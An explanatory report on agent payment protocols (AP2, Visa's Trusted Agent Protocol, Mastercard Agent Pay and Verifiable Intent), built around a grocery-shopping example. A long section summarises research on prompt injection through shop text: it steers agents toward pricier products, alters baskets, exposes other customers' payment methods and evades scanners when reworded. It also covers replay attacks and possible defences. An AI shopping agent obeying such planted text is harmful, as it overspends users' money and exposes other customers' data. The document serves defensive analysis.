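On Friday morning the agent fills a basket at Northside, and Northside signs a checkout for $70. The agent decides that the basket fits Ana's limits. Instead of going back to the approval screen, it closes the mandates itself, with the private key that matches K:

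```
H = Hash(Northside's signed checkout)

CLOSED CHECKOUT MANDATE
  signed checkout    vegetable box $28, coffee $17, olive oil $25; total $70
  checkout_hash      H
  closes             Hash(open checkout mandate)
  signed with        agent key

CLOSED PAYMENT MANDATE
  transaction_id     H
  payee              Northside Grocers
  amount             7000 cents (USD)
  card               card ending 4242
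  closes             Hash(open payment mandate)
  signed with        agent key
```

The order then follows steps 6 to 9 above, except that the agent sends each open mandate with its closed one. The agent's signature has authority only because Ana's signed mandate contains K and the order stays within her limits.

Open mandates are riskier than closed ones because whoever controls the agent key can choose the details left open. AP2 therefore recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish the job, and the mandates in its worked examples last one hour. This advice is easy to follow for Friday's groceries but hard for another of AP2's examples, buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100, because the drop might take months.

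If a shop cannot tell whether an order meets the limits, it can return an error called `unresolved_constraint`. The agent then asks Ana to come back and approve the finished basket directly. A shop can also require her direct approval when the request is vague.

### Who checks what

Before Northside completes the order, it must verify that an unbroken chain of signatures links Ana's key to the agent key, that the hash in the closed checkout mandate matches the checkout Northside signed, and that the basket satisfies every limit in the open mandate. Northside may hire its payment company to run these checks.

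The limit on items needs more care than a simple comparison. Suppose Ana had asked for two coffees, one of them "House Blend or Dark Roast" and the other "House Blend" only, and the basket contains one bag of each. A naive program might match the House Blend to the flexible request. It would then have only Dark Roast left for the strict one, and would reject a basket that Ana had allowed. AP2 suggests treating this as a maximum-flow problem, a standard calculation that finds the pairing with the most matches. The basket passes only if

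`quantity matched = quantity Ana listed = quantity in the basket`

so nothing may be missing and nothing may be extra. A $2 bag of lemons makes the order fail. If Northside has run out of olive oil, the agent can't buy just the vegetables and coffee under this mandate either.

The strictness protects Ana from surprises, but it also means that AP2 has no ready-made way to express "groceries". Its limit on goods is a list of product numbers. For an open-ended weekly shop, Ana's mandate could leave the list out, and then it would permit anything Northside sells for up to $80, wine and gift cards included. Or someone could define a new kind of limit, such as a product category, which AP2 allows. Every shop would need to support it, because a verifier must treat a limit it doesn't recognise as failed. Until shops agree on such a limit, AP2 fits an errand with named products much better than it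 fits the permission Ana actually wants to give. (AP2 does define a running budget for repeated orders, but somebody has to keep the total.)

The payment wallet, and the card network if it takes part, check the payment mandate's signatures, payee, card and amount in the same way, and release the token only if all of them are correct. The processor then confirms that the token belongs to Northside's checkout. Each party does its own checks instead of relying on the agent's word that another party has approved the order.

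Version 0.2 of AP2 still has inconsistencies that affect these checks. For example, it defines the limit on amounts in whole cents, but one of its short examples sets a maximum of 100.50. If one program reads the field in cents and another reads it in whole currency units, the limits they enforce for Ana could differ by a factor of a hundred.

### Why both mandates carry the same hash

H, the hash of the checkout that Northside signed, appears as `checkout_hash` in the checkout mandate and as `transaction_id` in the payment mandate. If someone stole the payment mandate and tried to use it for a different basket, the new basket would have a different hash and the processor would refuse the payment. If Northside raised the price of the olive oil after Ana's agent had signed, the revised checkout's hash would not match H either.

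The hash also keeps the shopping list from the payment companies. The payment wallet receives H, $70 and Northside's name, but not the basket. If Ana later disputes the charge, an investigator who obtains both mandates can match them by their shared hash.

This works only if the wallet can't guess the basket. Northside's range and prices are public, so without a salt a curious company could hash likely baskets until one produced H. AP2 prevents this by hashing the checkout together with Northside's signature. The specification requires a signature method that mixes in a fresh random number each time, but AP2's security guidance also allows other methods if the checkout itself contains enough randomness. The *AP2 Mandates Extension* to the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a common format in which agents and shops exchange baskets and orders, points out this conflict. UCP already puts an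 unpredictable identifier in every checkout.

### What the shop does not see

Ana's open checkout mandate lists Hill Street, which Northside doesn't need to know. The approval screen therefore applies selective disclosure to each shop and each acceptable product, and the agent reveals only the entries that an order needs. Northside sees its own name and product numbers 310, 114 and 208, but sees Hill Street's entries only as meaningless strings.

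The agent cannot widen its permission by hiding entries. Only revealed entries count, so if the agent withheld every shop's name, Northside would have to reject the mandate. Northside could still tell from the number of strings that Ana had a second shop in mind, so AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* lets the approval screen add decoys, random strings that stand for nothing.

Ana might most want to hide her $80 ceiling from the shop. A shop that knew the ceiling could price the same basket at $79, or suggest an extra that brought the total to just under $80. The ceiling is in the payment mandate, which AP2 intends for the payment companies. In practice, as UCP's extension describes, the payment token can contain that mandate, and the token passes through Northside on its way to the processor. Whether Northside can read the ceiling then depends on how the wallet packages the token.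 If Northside processes its own payments, which AP2 permits, it will have to read the payment mandate to check it.

Selective disclosure hides the alternatives Ana considered, but not what she bought. Northside still needs the basket and a delivery address.

### Receipts

When Northside accepts or rejects the checkout mandate, it must return a signed receipt with the result, the time, a hash of the closed mandate and, if it accepted the order, the order number. The processor sends a similar receipt for the payment to the agent, the payment wallet and any card network involved. The hash ties each receipt to one mandate, so Northside can't pair Friday's receipt with another day's order.

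Receipts also guard against double buying. Ana's open mandates allow either shop, so her agent could place a $70 order at Northside and another at Hill Street within the same second. Each shop would see a valid mandate and a basket within the limits. AP2 forbids the agent to reuse an open mandate until it receives a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. It also requires that the agent's language model be unable to tamper with the receipts.

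That rule binds the agent, the least trusted party in AP2. A sensible agent provider would keep the agent key in a separate program that won't sign a second order, and AP2 suggests something similar. If the provider hasn't done this, the payment wallet should be able to detect the duplicate because it receives both payment mandates. AP2 allows wallets, card networks and processors to reject overlapping mandates but does not require it. Requiring it would be safer for a single order like Ana's.

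If Ana contests the charge, the investigator recomputes H from the stored checkout and verifies both mandates against it. The investigator then hashes each closed mandate and compares the result with that mandate's receipt. If everything matches, the record shows what Northside offered, what the agent accepted, what limits applied to the agent and what the processor charged. Investigators in an ordinary card dispute have much less evidence. The record can't show whether someone had manipulated the agent before it chose the basket.

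### Ana's signature or her agent provider's

The mandates above say "signed with Ana's key". AP2 also allows an arrangement in which Ana has no key at all.

If she does have one, it comes with a credential from an organisation the shop trusts, most likely her bank. The bank issues a digital payment credential to a wallet on her phone, and the wallet holds the matching private key. When the agent needs a mandate signed, it sends a request to the wallet, which shows Ana the details and signs once she approves. Northside checks the bank's signature on the credential, then the wallet's signature on the mandate. It doesn't need to know Ana's agent provider, and Ana can use the same credential with any number of agents.

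AP2 calls the alternative the Trusted Agent Provider model. The agent provider shows Ana its own approval screen and, when she consents, signs the mandate with its own key. Under this model, the key that AP2's *Flow Examples* describes as the user's in its step-by-step purchases is the provider's. The sample open mandates in AP2's documentation are signed with a key named `agent-provider-key-1`.

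The choice affects one of AP2's main claims. According to its documentation, AP2 provides "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent from the user", meaning proof that the user can't later deny. Suppose Ana tells her bank that she never approved the $70 order. If her wallet signed the mandate, she has to explain a signature that her own phone made. A child who knew the passcode might have approved the order, but the signature is still evidence against her.

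If the agent provider signed, the record proves that the provider declared Ana's consent. Ana can still deny consenting, because none of the signatures in the record is hers. To settle the dispute, the bank would need the provider's logs from the approval screen. But the provider has an interest in the outcome, because it may have to pay if the agent bought without permission.

When Ana is away, the evidence is even less directly tied to her. The provider's key signs the open mandates and the agent's key signs the closed ones. Most consumer agents run on the provider's servers, which gives the provider control of both keys. The provider may also supply the approval screen and the payment wallet. Northside would then receive a complete chain of valid signatures, but at every step on Ana's side the provider would be vouching for itself.

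AP2 requires the provider to keep its signing key out of the agent's reach and to use it only through the approval screen, but a shop can't tell from a signature whether the provider complied. Theft of the provider's key would also do more damage than theft of the key on Ana's phone, because the thief could sign mandates for all the provider's customers instead of only for Ana.

The companion documents describe this reliance differently. UCP's extension states explicitly that the shop trusts the provider's signature to imply the user's consent. A shorter introduction from UCP says that AP2 eliminates the need for middleman "trust referees", which is hard to reconcile with a provider certifying its own customer's consent. Aviv and colleagues say more precisely that a mandate represents the user's authorisation only if the verifier has validated the user's credential or trusts the provider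 responsible for the approval screen.

Provider signatures are still useful because they work for shoppers whose banks don't issue digital payment credentials, and they require nothing new on Ana's phone. A large agent provider is also a known company that a shop can contract with, suspend or sue. For $70 of groceries, a shop may reasonably decide that a provider's signature is enough. But then the contract protects the shop and the signature adds little, so AP2's language about undeniable proof should apply only to mandates signed with the user's own key.

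Even Ana's own signature proves what she agreed to only if her wallet showed her what she was signing. A sample request in AP2's documentation, for the purchase of a $150 rabbit, has two parts. One contains the text for the confirmation screen (the shop, the price and a table listing the rabbit), and the other contains the mandates that the wallet will sign. The agent prepares both. If the wallet displayed the first part without comparing it with the second, Ana could approve a rabbit and sign for something else. AP2 makes the approval screen responsible for showing the contents of the mandate, so a correctly built wallet would catch the mismatch. The shop relies on the bank to have issued the credential to such a wallet.

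AP2 mentions a possible future intermediate option in which verifiers trust a key on the user's device, such as a passkey, without a full credential from a bank. That would give Ana a signature of her own at little extra cost, but shops would still need a way to know that the passkey is hers.

### What the specification leaves out

Ana's agent might hand part of the shopping to a specialist, such as an agent for choosing olive oil. The specification says that agents could in principle pass a mandate to one another, but the current version doesn't cover this. Ana's open mandate contains only one public key, K, so the specialist can't close the mandate with its own key. It could send its choice back for Ana's agent to sign. The two agents could instead share the private key that matches K, but then no one could tell afterwards which of them had placed the order.

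AP2 also offers little support for cancelling a mandate. It recommends that the agent give users a way to manage active mandates, which helps if the agent is working properly. But AP2 defines no message for notifying Northside that Ana changed her mind on Friday morning. AP2 has four standard error codes and UCP's extension adds seven, including one for an expired mandate but none for a revoked one. If a thief has the agent key, the shop's main protection is the mandate's expiry date.

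AP2 also sets no rules on how long anyone must keep the evidence or how an investigator obtains it. The payment wallet can keep the payment mandate, which contains H but no basket. Only the agent and the shop are sure to have the checkout mandate, which contains the basket, and either might be about to lose the dispute. The specification says an automatic way to request the missing mandate, using H as the reference, would be very useful, but leaves it for later.

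If Northside's database reorders the fields of an old checkout or drops an empty one, the recomputed hash won't equal H and the evidence will look forged. Under AP2, the parties should therefore keep the mandates in their original encoded form, with the salts and revealed entries. Under UCP, shops and agents put the fields into a standard order before signing, so that a system can rebuild the same string months later. Reordering is then harmless, but a missing field still invalidates the signature.

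AP2 also leaves disputes for others to settle. It aims to supply evidence that card networks can use to work out who is accountable, but it has no rule about who pays. If Ana had allowed two sizes of olive oil and the agent picked the $25 litre when she would have preferred the small bottle, both mandates would verify, and the card network would still have to decide what to do about her complaint.

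## Purchases that are validly signed but not wanted: security experiments

Suppose Northside sells a $17 bag of coffee and a $25 bag, and Ana's mandate allows either. She would be happy with the cheaper one, but something on the product page persuades her agent to choose the $25 bag. Northside signs the checkout, the agent signs the mandates, and every check in AP2 succeeds. The signatures show that Ana let this agent buy coffee and that nobody changed the order afterwards. They don't protect the agent's choice of bag, which it can't make without reading the shop's text.

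### A small first test

In January, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) published the first prompt-injection tests of AP2 in *Whispers of Wealth*. They built a shopping agent on the protocol's first version, ran it on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it each time to find basketball shoes for outdoor use. In ten ordinary trials, it ranked sensible products first. In ten trials with hostile text in one product's description, it ranked that product first every time, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the shopper's request. In another ten trials, a dishonest user tried to persuade the agent to reveal another customer's data and succeeded twice.

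Debi and colleagues tested one model on one errand, with ten trials per condition. Their experiment showed that the attack was possible, but it was too small to show which agents were vulnerable or how badly. They did not test a defence.

### Three manipulations through shop text

In September, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) ran a much larger test, described in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*. They attacked the unmodified sample agents that Google publishes with version 0.2 of AP2, though the paper uses the first version's names for the mandates (intent, cart and payment). The user is honest in all their attacks, and the hostile text comes from a shop that the marketplace has admitted.

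| Manipulation | Result when it works | Model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-account look-up | The agent fetches another customer's payment methods from the payment wallet | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Altered basket | The basket contains an item, price or payee that differs from what the shop displayed | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Steered choice | The agent recommends the dearer of two genuine products that fit the request | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66 of 90 (73.3%) |

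A wrong-account look-up exposes a card's label, such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", and not the full number.

The table covers Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which the sample agents use by default, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The older model made the steered choice in 23.3% of trials, and upgrading to the newer one roughly tripled that rate.

The researchers rewrote their hostile text over three rounds against undefended agents, and with the same model the success rate of wrong-account look-ups rose from 32% to 60% and then 90%. The final figure measures what a patient attacker can achieve, not how often a shop will cheat Ana. It is the more useful number for a payment system, because a dishonest shop can also keep trying until something works.

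### Instructions and false facts

The look-up and basket attacks in the table depend on the agent obeying an instruction in the shop's text. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, and some models do so reliably. A steered choice requires only a false statement about the products. An agent can't ignore every statement a shop makes about its products, because it needs that information to shop. To resist the attack, it has to notice that acting on a particular claim would cost its principal money, and check the claim first.

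Louck and colleagues tried the steered choice on seventeen Google models, from small ones that anyone can download to the larger Pro versions. It worked on all of them, at rates between 23.3% and 73.3%. Greater capability didn't help much, since Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the false claim in 61.9% of trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 67.1%. (An early run had scored Gemini 2.5 Pro at zero, but only because a length limit cut off its replies before it named a product.)

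The team also tested two models from other companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed the claim in 41.1% of trials, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so in 1.2%. Claude Opus 5 instead checked availability with the shop, declined to recommend an unfamiliar expensive brand, or suggested another product. Developers therefore seem able to train models to resist such claims, but a shopper cannot tell from the maker's name whether a model will resist. In a separate test of wrong-account look-ups, one Google model leaked in 5% of trials and another in 95%.

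The same weakness appeared in Google's consumer assistant. When the researchers pasted their most effective claim into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant fetched a web page containing the same claim, it recommended the more expensive product in all twelve trials. It never did so when the page lacked the claim. The assistant apparently filters what users type but not the pages it fetches, which is how a shop's text would reach it. The samples are small and these were recommendations, not purchases, but the difference between typed and fetched claims is unlikely to be due to chance.

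The false claim also steered the choices of two agent systems unrelated to AP2 in 59 of 60 trials. Neither system made the steered choice in any of 60 trials without the claim. Any agent that reads a seller's text and then chooses for someone else can be steered this way, whichever payment protocol it uses.

### A defence that checks the order, not the text

Louck and colleagues also built a defence called A-VIP. It includes a scanner for hostile text, but they don't rely on it because language models got 79% of the basket-altering instructions past it by rewriting them and trying again. The main checks examine the agent's actions instead of the text.

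A-VIP prevents the agent from choosing which customer's payment methods to look up. In the sample code, the agent tells the payment wallet whose payment methods to list. Under A-VIP, it sends only the current session number, and the wallet uses the login to identify the session as Ana's. The wallet then returns a single-use token that works only for that session, basket and shop. Hostile text can still prompt the agent to request someone else's cards, but the request has no field for naming another person. The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary access check at the wallet would also stop the leak. The token also prevents another shop from reusing what the wallet released.

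For baskets, A-VIP records each product and price when the shop displays it, and later compares the signed basket with that record. It accepts the basket only if

- every line matches a product and price that the shop displayed
- no quantity exceeds what the user asked for
- the total equals the sum of the lines
- the money goes to the shop that displayed the goods.

The order fails if the basket lists coffee at $19 when Northside displayed it at $17, or if it contains a $6 gift box that Northside never displayed. Delivery and tax pass if they are listed as separate lines. Because the checks use only comparisons and arithmetic, rewording the text doesn't help an attacker. In the tests, the checks stopped all seven types of altered basket without rejecting a legitimate order.

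The same checks stopped none of 68 baskets in which the agent's choice had been steered. Ana's $25 coffee is a real product at its displayed price, the total is right, and Northside is the correct payee. A program that compares the basket with the listing finds no mismatch, because the false claim changed which product the agent picked, and the basket still describes that product accurately.

The remaining check is on price. If the user has set no budget and the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest one that fits the request, A-VIP requires the agent to ask the user first. This rule flagged all 68 baskets for confirmation, but that was almost guaranteed because every promoted product cost more than the cheapest match. The rule does not catch an attacker who promotes a product at the same price as the cheapest match. It also interrupts honest shoppers: in 24 legitimate requests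 where the more expensive product was the right one, it interrupted all 16 shoppers who had set no budget and none of the 8 who had.

The exception for budgets is a problem for Ana because it treats a budget as permission to spend up to that amount. With her $300 budget, her agent could switch from the $17 bag to the $25 bag without asking. This contradicts Louck and colleagues' claim that stating a budget removes needless questions without reducing protection. A household would probably do better with a rule that the agent must ask whenever a familiar item costs noticeably more than last time, however much of the month's budget is left.

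The researchers reported the look-up attack to Google, which accepted it as a bug of moderate severity and assigned an engineer to it. The attack still worked when the paper came out, and Google was still reviewing the steered choice.

### Forty-eight threats

Shop text is only one way to attack a purchase. In August, Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and grouped them by what the attacker corrupts. Ten corrupt the information an agent uses to draft a mandate. Nine make the wrong party appear to have signed, and thirteen subvert software or services that the parties trust. Another nine break the link between a mandate and its transaction, and seven damage the records an investigator would need.

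They gave each threat a severity score out of ten:

`score = (base score + agent score) / 2 × 0.97`

The base score comes from CVSS, the usual scale for software flaws. The agent score adds up ten features, such as autonomy, memory and tool use, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. The factor 0.97 applies because the attacks have been demonstrated but nobody has yet seen them used in production. Hostile text that reaches the agent before it drafts a mandate has a base score of 8.3 and an agent score of 6.5, which gives a final score of 7.2, within the high range of 7.0 to 8.9.

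Severity depends on how a company sets AP2 up, so the team scored the threats under five arrangements, including a marketplace and one in which the buyer's and the shop's agents share a tool server. Eight of the 48 threats rated high in at least one arrangement. One person assigned the scores. Eight outside raters then applied the same method to a sample of 25 threats, and their severity bands matched the original in 111 of 120 ratings, so the method is repeatable. However, the scores are for setups without any defences, and they provide little information about how likely an attack is.

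The team then carried out five attacks that together covered all eight high-rated threats. They used their own test system, so the attacks show that these failures can happen, but not that a commercial service would have them or that a card issuer's fraud checks would let the payment through.

In one demonstration, a user asked for a camera for at most $50. The agent had taken in misleading information from the shop and had a weakened internal check, and it drafted a mandate with an $80 limit and no restriction on who could receive the money. The approval screen accurately showed the $80 limit, described as room for extra costs at checkout, and the user approved it. The shop then charged $80 for the same camera, within the approved limit.

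This exposes a weakness in AP2's design, because the agent drafts the limits meant to restrain it. Aviv and colleagues propose that the approval screen show the exact maximum, clearly indicate when a mandate has no list of payees, and reject any maximum above what the user asked for. The screen would need a reliable record of the original request from a source other than the agent.

Another demonstration involved a thief with a stolen card. Google's sample code lets the agent attach its own unsigned information about how risky a payment is. The thief's agent reported a low risk, so the payment companies skipped the extra check meant to catch stolen cards. The remedy is to accept such information only if an authorised source has signed it.

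*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) reports 14 flaws in AP2's reference code that improving the model would not fix. It demonstrates a live attack for only one of them, and the evidence for the other 13 is analysis of the code.

### Using a mandate twice

Replay means presenting a valid mandate again. A thief may do this on purpose, and a badly written agent may accidentally resend an order after a connection drops. On the scale used by Aviv and colleagues, replay scores 6.3 with one agent on each side and 6.7 with several, both in the medium band. Its base score is 8.9, higher than the 8.3 for hostile text, but averaging lowers it because the attack barely depends on a language model, a distinction that probably doesn't matter to a shopper who pays twice.

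In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) simulated replays at eBay against AP2's first version. A verifier that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none of them, since a copied mandate has the same valid signature and expiry date as the original. They added two checks.

The first ties each mandate to its setting. The mandate contains a hash of the task, the agent, the shop and the permitted action:

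`context hash = Hash(task, agent, shop, permitted action)`

The verifier hashes the request it receives in the same way and rejects the mandate if the two hashes differ, so a mandate for Northside fails at Hill Street.

The other check uses a random number in each mandate that works only once. The verifier looks up the number and marks it as used in one indivisible step, so two copies that arrive together cannot both pass. Both checks are needed because the hash still allows a second use at the right shop, while a thief could get past the single-use number by using the mandate at another shop first.

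With both checks, the verifier stopped every simulated replay and took about 3.8 milliseconds per mandate at 10,000 transactions a second. It can delete each number when the mandate expires, so its records don't grow indefinitely. The weaker verifier stopped none of the replays, but the team designed it without the checks needed to stop these attacks, so the comparison is less impressive than it looks. The speed is more informative because it removes the main excuse for leaving the checks out.

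Version 0.2 of AP2 adds similar links between the mandate, the basket and the agent key, but rejecting overlapping mandates is still optional. Aviv and colleagues also showed that an attacker could make an agent fall back to the first version, which lacks the new protections, unless the agent refuses.

Ana's agent should be able to use the same open mandate again next week, but nobody should be able to charge her twice for this week's order. Each closed mandate must therefore work only once.

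### Do limits bound the damage?

AP2's designers expect some prompt injections to succeed and rely on limits to contain them. According to AP2's security guidance, enforcing the limits in a mandate keeps the worst-case effects "strictly bounded". AP2's documentation describes the aim as constraining agents "without them having to be inherently trustworthy". Banks cap daily cash withdrawals for a similar reason, to limit how much a thief can take with a stolen card.

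Results from Louck and colleagues partly support this. The researchers collected manipulated purchases from 27 models and ran AP2's own limit checks on them. A list of allowed payees stopped all 634 payments redirected to an attacker. A ceiling at the requested price stopped all 534 inflated prices but none of the 597 unwanted extras, because the extras left the total unchanged. A tight ceiling also stopped all 567 switches to a more expensive product, but a generous one let them through. The team ran these checks on recorded outcomes and has not yet tested steered choices against the sample agent that shops while the user is away.

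Ana's permission is closer to the generous ceiling. AP2's *Payment Mandate* sets out limits she could combine, including a maximum per order, a total budget, and a frequency and number of orders. The budget does not reset each month, so "$300 a month" needs a new mandate every month. With only the budget, the $290 loaf of bread would still be approved. If Ana also limits each order to $80 and allows four weekly orders, one bad order can cost her at most $80 and a bad month at most $300. Both amounts are much lower than her card's credit limit, but the $300 limit holds only if somebody adds up the orders from both shops.

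A maximum does not prevent losses below it. If the agent buys the $25 coffee every week, Ana pays $32 extra over four orders and never comes near a limit. She may not notice, which makes small overcharges more attractive to a dishonest shop than a $290 loaf. AP2 limits how much each customer can lose, but the shop's total gain grows with the number of customers. A shop that did this to 10,000 households would take an extra $80,000 a week without exceeding the limits in any of their mandates.

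The kind of limit matters as well as its size. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that must make four payments, of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer has approved a substitute recipient for each payment but will allow only one substitution, and has decided to use it for the 12-unit payment. The payment service cannot yet verify that decision, and an attacker controls the agent.

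If the service caps substitutions by amount, the cap must be 12 units to allow the legitimate substitution. The attacker can then send the 12 units to the old recipient and all three small payments to substitutes, so 24 units go to the wrong people. If the service instead caps the number of substitutions at one, the attacker can misdirect the 12 units and one small payment, 16 units in all. In both cases, each misdirected payment has its own valid permission.

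The gain was smaller on more realistic data, between 2.7% and about 17% depending on the set of payments, and the team did not test AP2 itself. Still, a cap on the number of orders would not inconvenience Ana if she shops once a week, so she may as well have one.

All of this assumes that the mandate contains limits. In AP2 the list of limits is optional, and a mandate with an empty list passes because there is nothing to check. Louck and colleagues found that Google's sample agent for shoppers who are present leaves the list empty.

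A shopper who is present approves the finished basket, and that approval takes the place of a limit. It catches obvious errors, such as forty unwanted tins of anchovies, but works poorly against a steered choice, because Ana would see a $25 bag of coffee at its correct price and no sign of the $17 bag.

An empty list would be much worse in an open mandate, because whoever controlled the agent key could buy anything from any shop until the mandate expired, and AP2 would not limit the amount. The only safeguards left would be the card issuer's credit limit and fraud checks, and any shop or wallet cautious enough to refuse. The sample agent for absent shoppers, however, sets a payee list and a maximum amount. AP2 could require both in every open payment mandate, which would burden honest agents very little.

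## Card networks: how a shop recognises an approved agent

The limits in a mandate matter only once Northside has let Ana's agent into its website. Many shops still try to keep software out, and an agent that is still comparing coffee prices has no mandate to show. Visa and Mastercard therefore approve agents in advance and publish those agents' public keys. The agents sign their requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signatures to tell them from other automated traffic.

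Both networks built their schemes on Web Bot Auth, a method proposed by Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites and filters out unwanted visitors. Websites have usually recognised software by the name it gives and the internet address it comes from. Software can fake both, as Lohe and Allen point out in *Securing agentic commerce*, Cloudflare's account of the two schemes. Under Web Bot Auth, the software signs each request with a private key, and only the holder of that key can produce the signature.

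### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Visa released the Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. An agent provider registers its agent with Visa, and if Visa approves the agent, it lists the agent's public key in a directory. When Ana's agent then opens the coffee page at Northside, its request looks roughly like this:

```
domain       northside.example
path         /coffee
created      09:00
expires      10:00
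keyid        (which public key to use)
alg          Ed25519 (the signature method)
nonce        (a long random string, never used twice)
tag          agent-browser-auth
signature    Sign(agent's private key, all of the above)
```

Northside doesn't have to check this itself. If Cloudflare delivers its pages, Cloudflare runs seven checks before the request reaches the shop:

1. Confirm that the request contains a signature and the fields that describe it.
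2. Read the `keyid` and find the matching public key, among Cloudflare's stored copies or else in the network's directory.
3. Confirm that the current time falls between `created` and `expires`.
4. Look for the nonce among those it has recently seen, and reject the request if it is there.
5. Check the tag, which must be `agent-browser-auth` for an agent that is browsing and `agent-payer-auth` for one that is paying.
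6. Rebuild the exact text that the agent should have signed.
7. Verify the signature over that text with the public key.

(The sample request that Lohe and Allen print would fail the fifth check, because its tag is the general `web-bot-auth`.)

If a thief captures the agent's request and sends it again, the copy fails at Hill Street because the signature covers Northside's domain, and at Northside's checkout because the path is different. If the thief sends the copy to the same coffee page before 10:00, Cloudflare rejects it because it has already received that nonce. After 10:00, the copy fails because the signature has expired. Cloudflare's servers need to share their list of nonces, or the copy would work at any server that had not received the original.

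In its public documentation for the *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), Visa promises shops proof that an agent "is legitimate and has the user's permission to act". The signature is much stronger evidence that the agent is legitimate than that it has the user's permission. Nothing in the sample request identifies a cardholder, and the signing key probably belongs to the agent provider's product as a whole. If so, every customer's agent signs with the same key.

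Two optional parts of the protocol can contain information about Ana. The first, consumer recognition, can include her email address, phone number or loyalty number if she has agreed to share them. Northside can then find her account and credit her points. The second can include a Payment Account Reference, a fixed number that stands for her card account without revealing the card number. The reference is the same at every shop, so Northside and Hill Street could use it to match their records of her.

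According to Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration*, the agent signs both parts with the same private key it uses to sign the web request. Ana makes none of these three signatures, so Northside has only the approved agent's claim that it is acting for her, much as it has only the provider's claim when an agent provider signs an AP2 mandate. Shops may be able to get better evidence. In *Preparing for Agentic Commerce*, Mastercard advises them to look for an ID token signed by a login provider and to check that a nonce ties the payment details to the request.

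Visa can remove a misbehaving agent from its directory, but a checker that stores copies of the keys, as Cloudflare does, may keep accepting the agent until it refreshes them. Removal also affects all of the provider's customers, so it does not help if only Ana wants to cancel.

Despite these weaknesses, the protocol requires very little work from a shop. More than 175 million places accept Visa, and in *From bot to buyer*, Visa argues that they cannot each build a custom connection to every AI platform. Cloudflare has planned a ready-made rule that would let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard past a site's other bot protection. A small grocer could switch on this rule in an afternoon, whereas AP2 requires it to sign checkouts and verify mandates.

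### Agent Pay and tokens tied to an agent

Mastercard announced its own programme, Agent Pay, in April 2025. It also registers and verifies agents before they can buy anything, as PYMNTS's *Mastercard and PayPal Make Trust the Core of Agentic Commerce* describes. Shops can check the agents' Web Bot Auth signatures against Mastercard's directory.

The agent pays with an agentic token, a payment token that only that agent can use, so it never holds Ana's card number. The payments company Eco describes four stages. Ana enrols her card and sets a policy with a spending ceiling, the kinds of merchant allowed and an end date. Mastercard's token service creates a token bound to that policy, and the agent presents it at the checkout. Mastercard then checks the payment against the policy before approving it. Eco adds that the network's fraud scoring also uses which agent is paying and how recently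 the cardholder consented.

Northside's checkout form can stay as it is. Mastercard formats the token to fit the form's card fields, so the agent fills them in as Ana would. The shop's content delivery network checks the agent and Mastercard checks the token, and neither check requires new code at the shop.

How long a token lasts is less clear. Eco's *Mastercard Agent Pay Explained* describes it as limited to one session at one merchant, which is hard to reconcile with a policy that covers several kinds of merchant. Perhaps Mastercard creates a new token for each purchase under a standing policy. That would be safer, because a thief who copied Friday's token from Northside's records could not use it on Saturday or at another shop.

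A token is easier to cancel than a signed mandate. Every card payment goes to the network for approval, so once Ana cancels the token, the next attempt fails even if nobody has told Northside. But a policy that only limits the kinds of merchant doesn't restrict what the agent buys from them, so it could spend a whole $80 grocery allowance on gin.

### Verifiable Intent, layer by layer

If Ana complains about the gin, the web signature and the token show that an approved agent used her card within its limits, but they don't record what she asked for. In March 2026, Mastercard published Verifiable Intent, a format for such a record that it developed with Google. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, presents it as a shared record that shoppers, shops and card issuers can consult in a dispute.

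The record is a chain of credentials, each of which names the key that must sign the next. If Ana delegates a $70 order, the chain contains the following:

| Layer | Signed with | Lifetime | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider's key | About a year | Ana's email address, the last four digits of her card, the card network, and the public half of a key on her phone |
| 2 | Key on Ana's phone | 24 hours to 30 days | Her shops, products and spending limits, and the agent's public key |
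| 3a | Agent key | About 5 minutes | The $70 payment, the card, and the hash of the checkout |
| 3b | Agent key | About 5 minutes | The basket that Northside signed, and the same hash |

The credential provider in the first layer, which could be Ana's bank, vouches for her and her phone's key but gives no permission to buy anything. Ana gives that permission in the second layer. In the third, the agent applies it to one order, sending 3a to the card network and 3b to the shop. As in AP2, the shared hash links 3a and 3b without revealing to Mastercard which groceries are in the order.

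If Ana is present and approves the finished basket, there are only two layers. The second contains the final order and lasts about 15 minutes. It names no agent key, because the agent only forwards it.

Nearly all of this will be familiar from AP2. When Ana delegates, the second layer holds her open mandates and the third holds the closed ones, and the two specifications share the field names `transaction_id` and `checkout_hash`. One important difference is that AP2 allows the agent provider to sign a mandate in place of the user, whereas Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) always requires the key on the user's device for the second layer. Ana's agent provider therefore could not invent her consent. However, Mastercard's specification does not cover how keys are provisioned, so everyone relies on the credential provider to have linked the right key to the right person.

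Selective disclosure hides from each party whatever it doesn't need, so neither Northside nor the card network sees the full record. The agent has wider access because it chooses the products, creates the checkout and builds both halves of the third layer. If it runs on its provider's servers, the provider could see the basket, the payment and the limits together. Mobile ID World's *Mastercard and Google Put Passkeys at the Heart of AI Payments* reports that no single participant sees the full record, but this may not hold for the agent or its provider.

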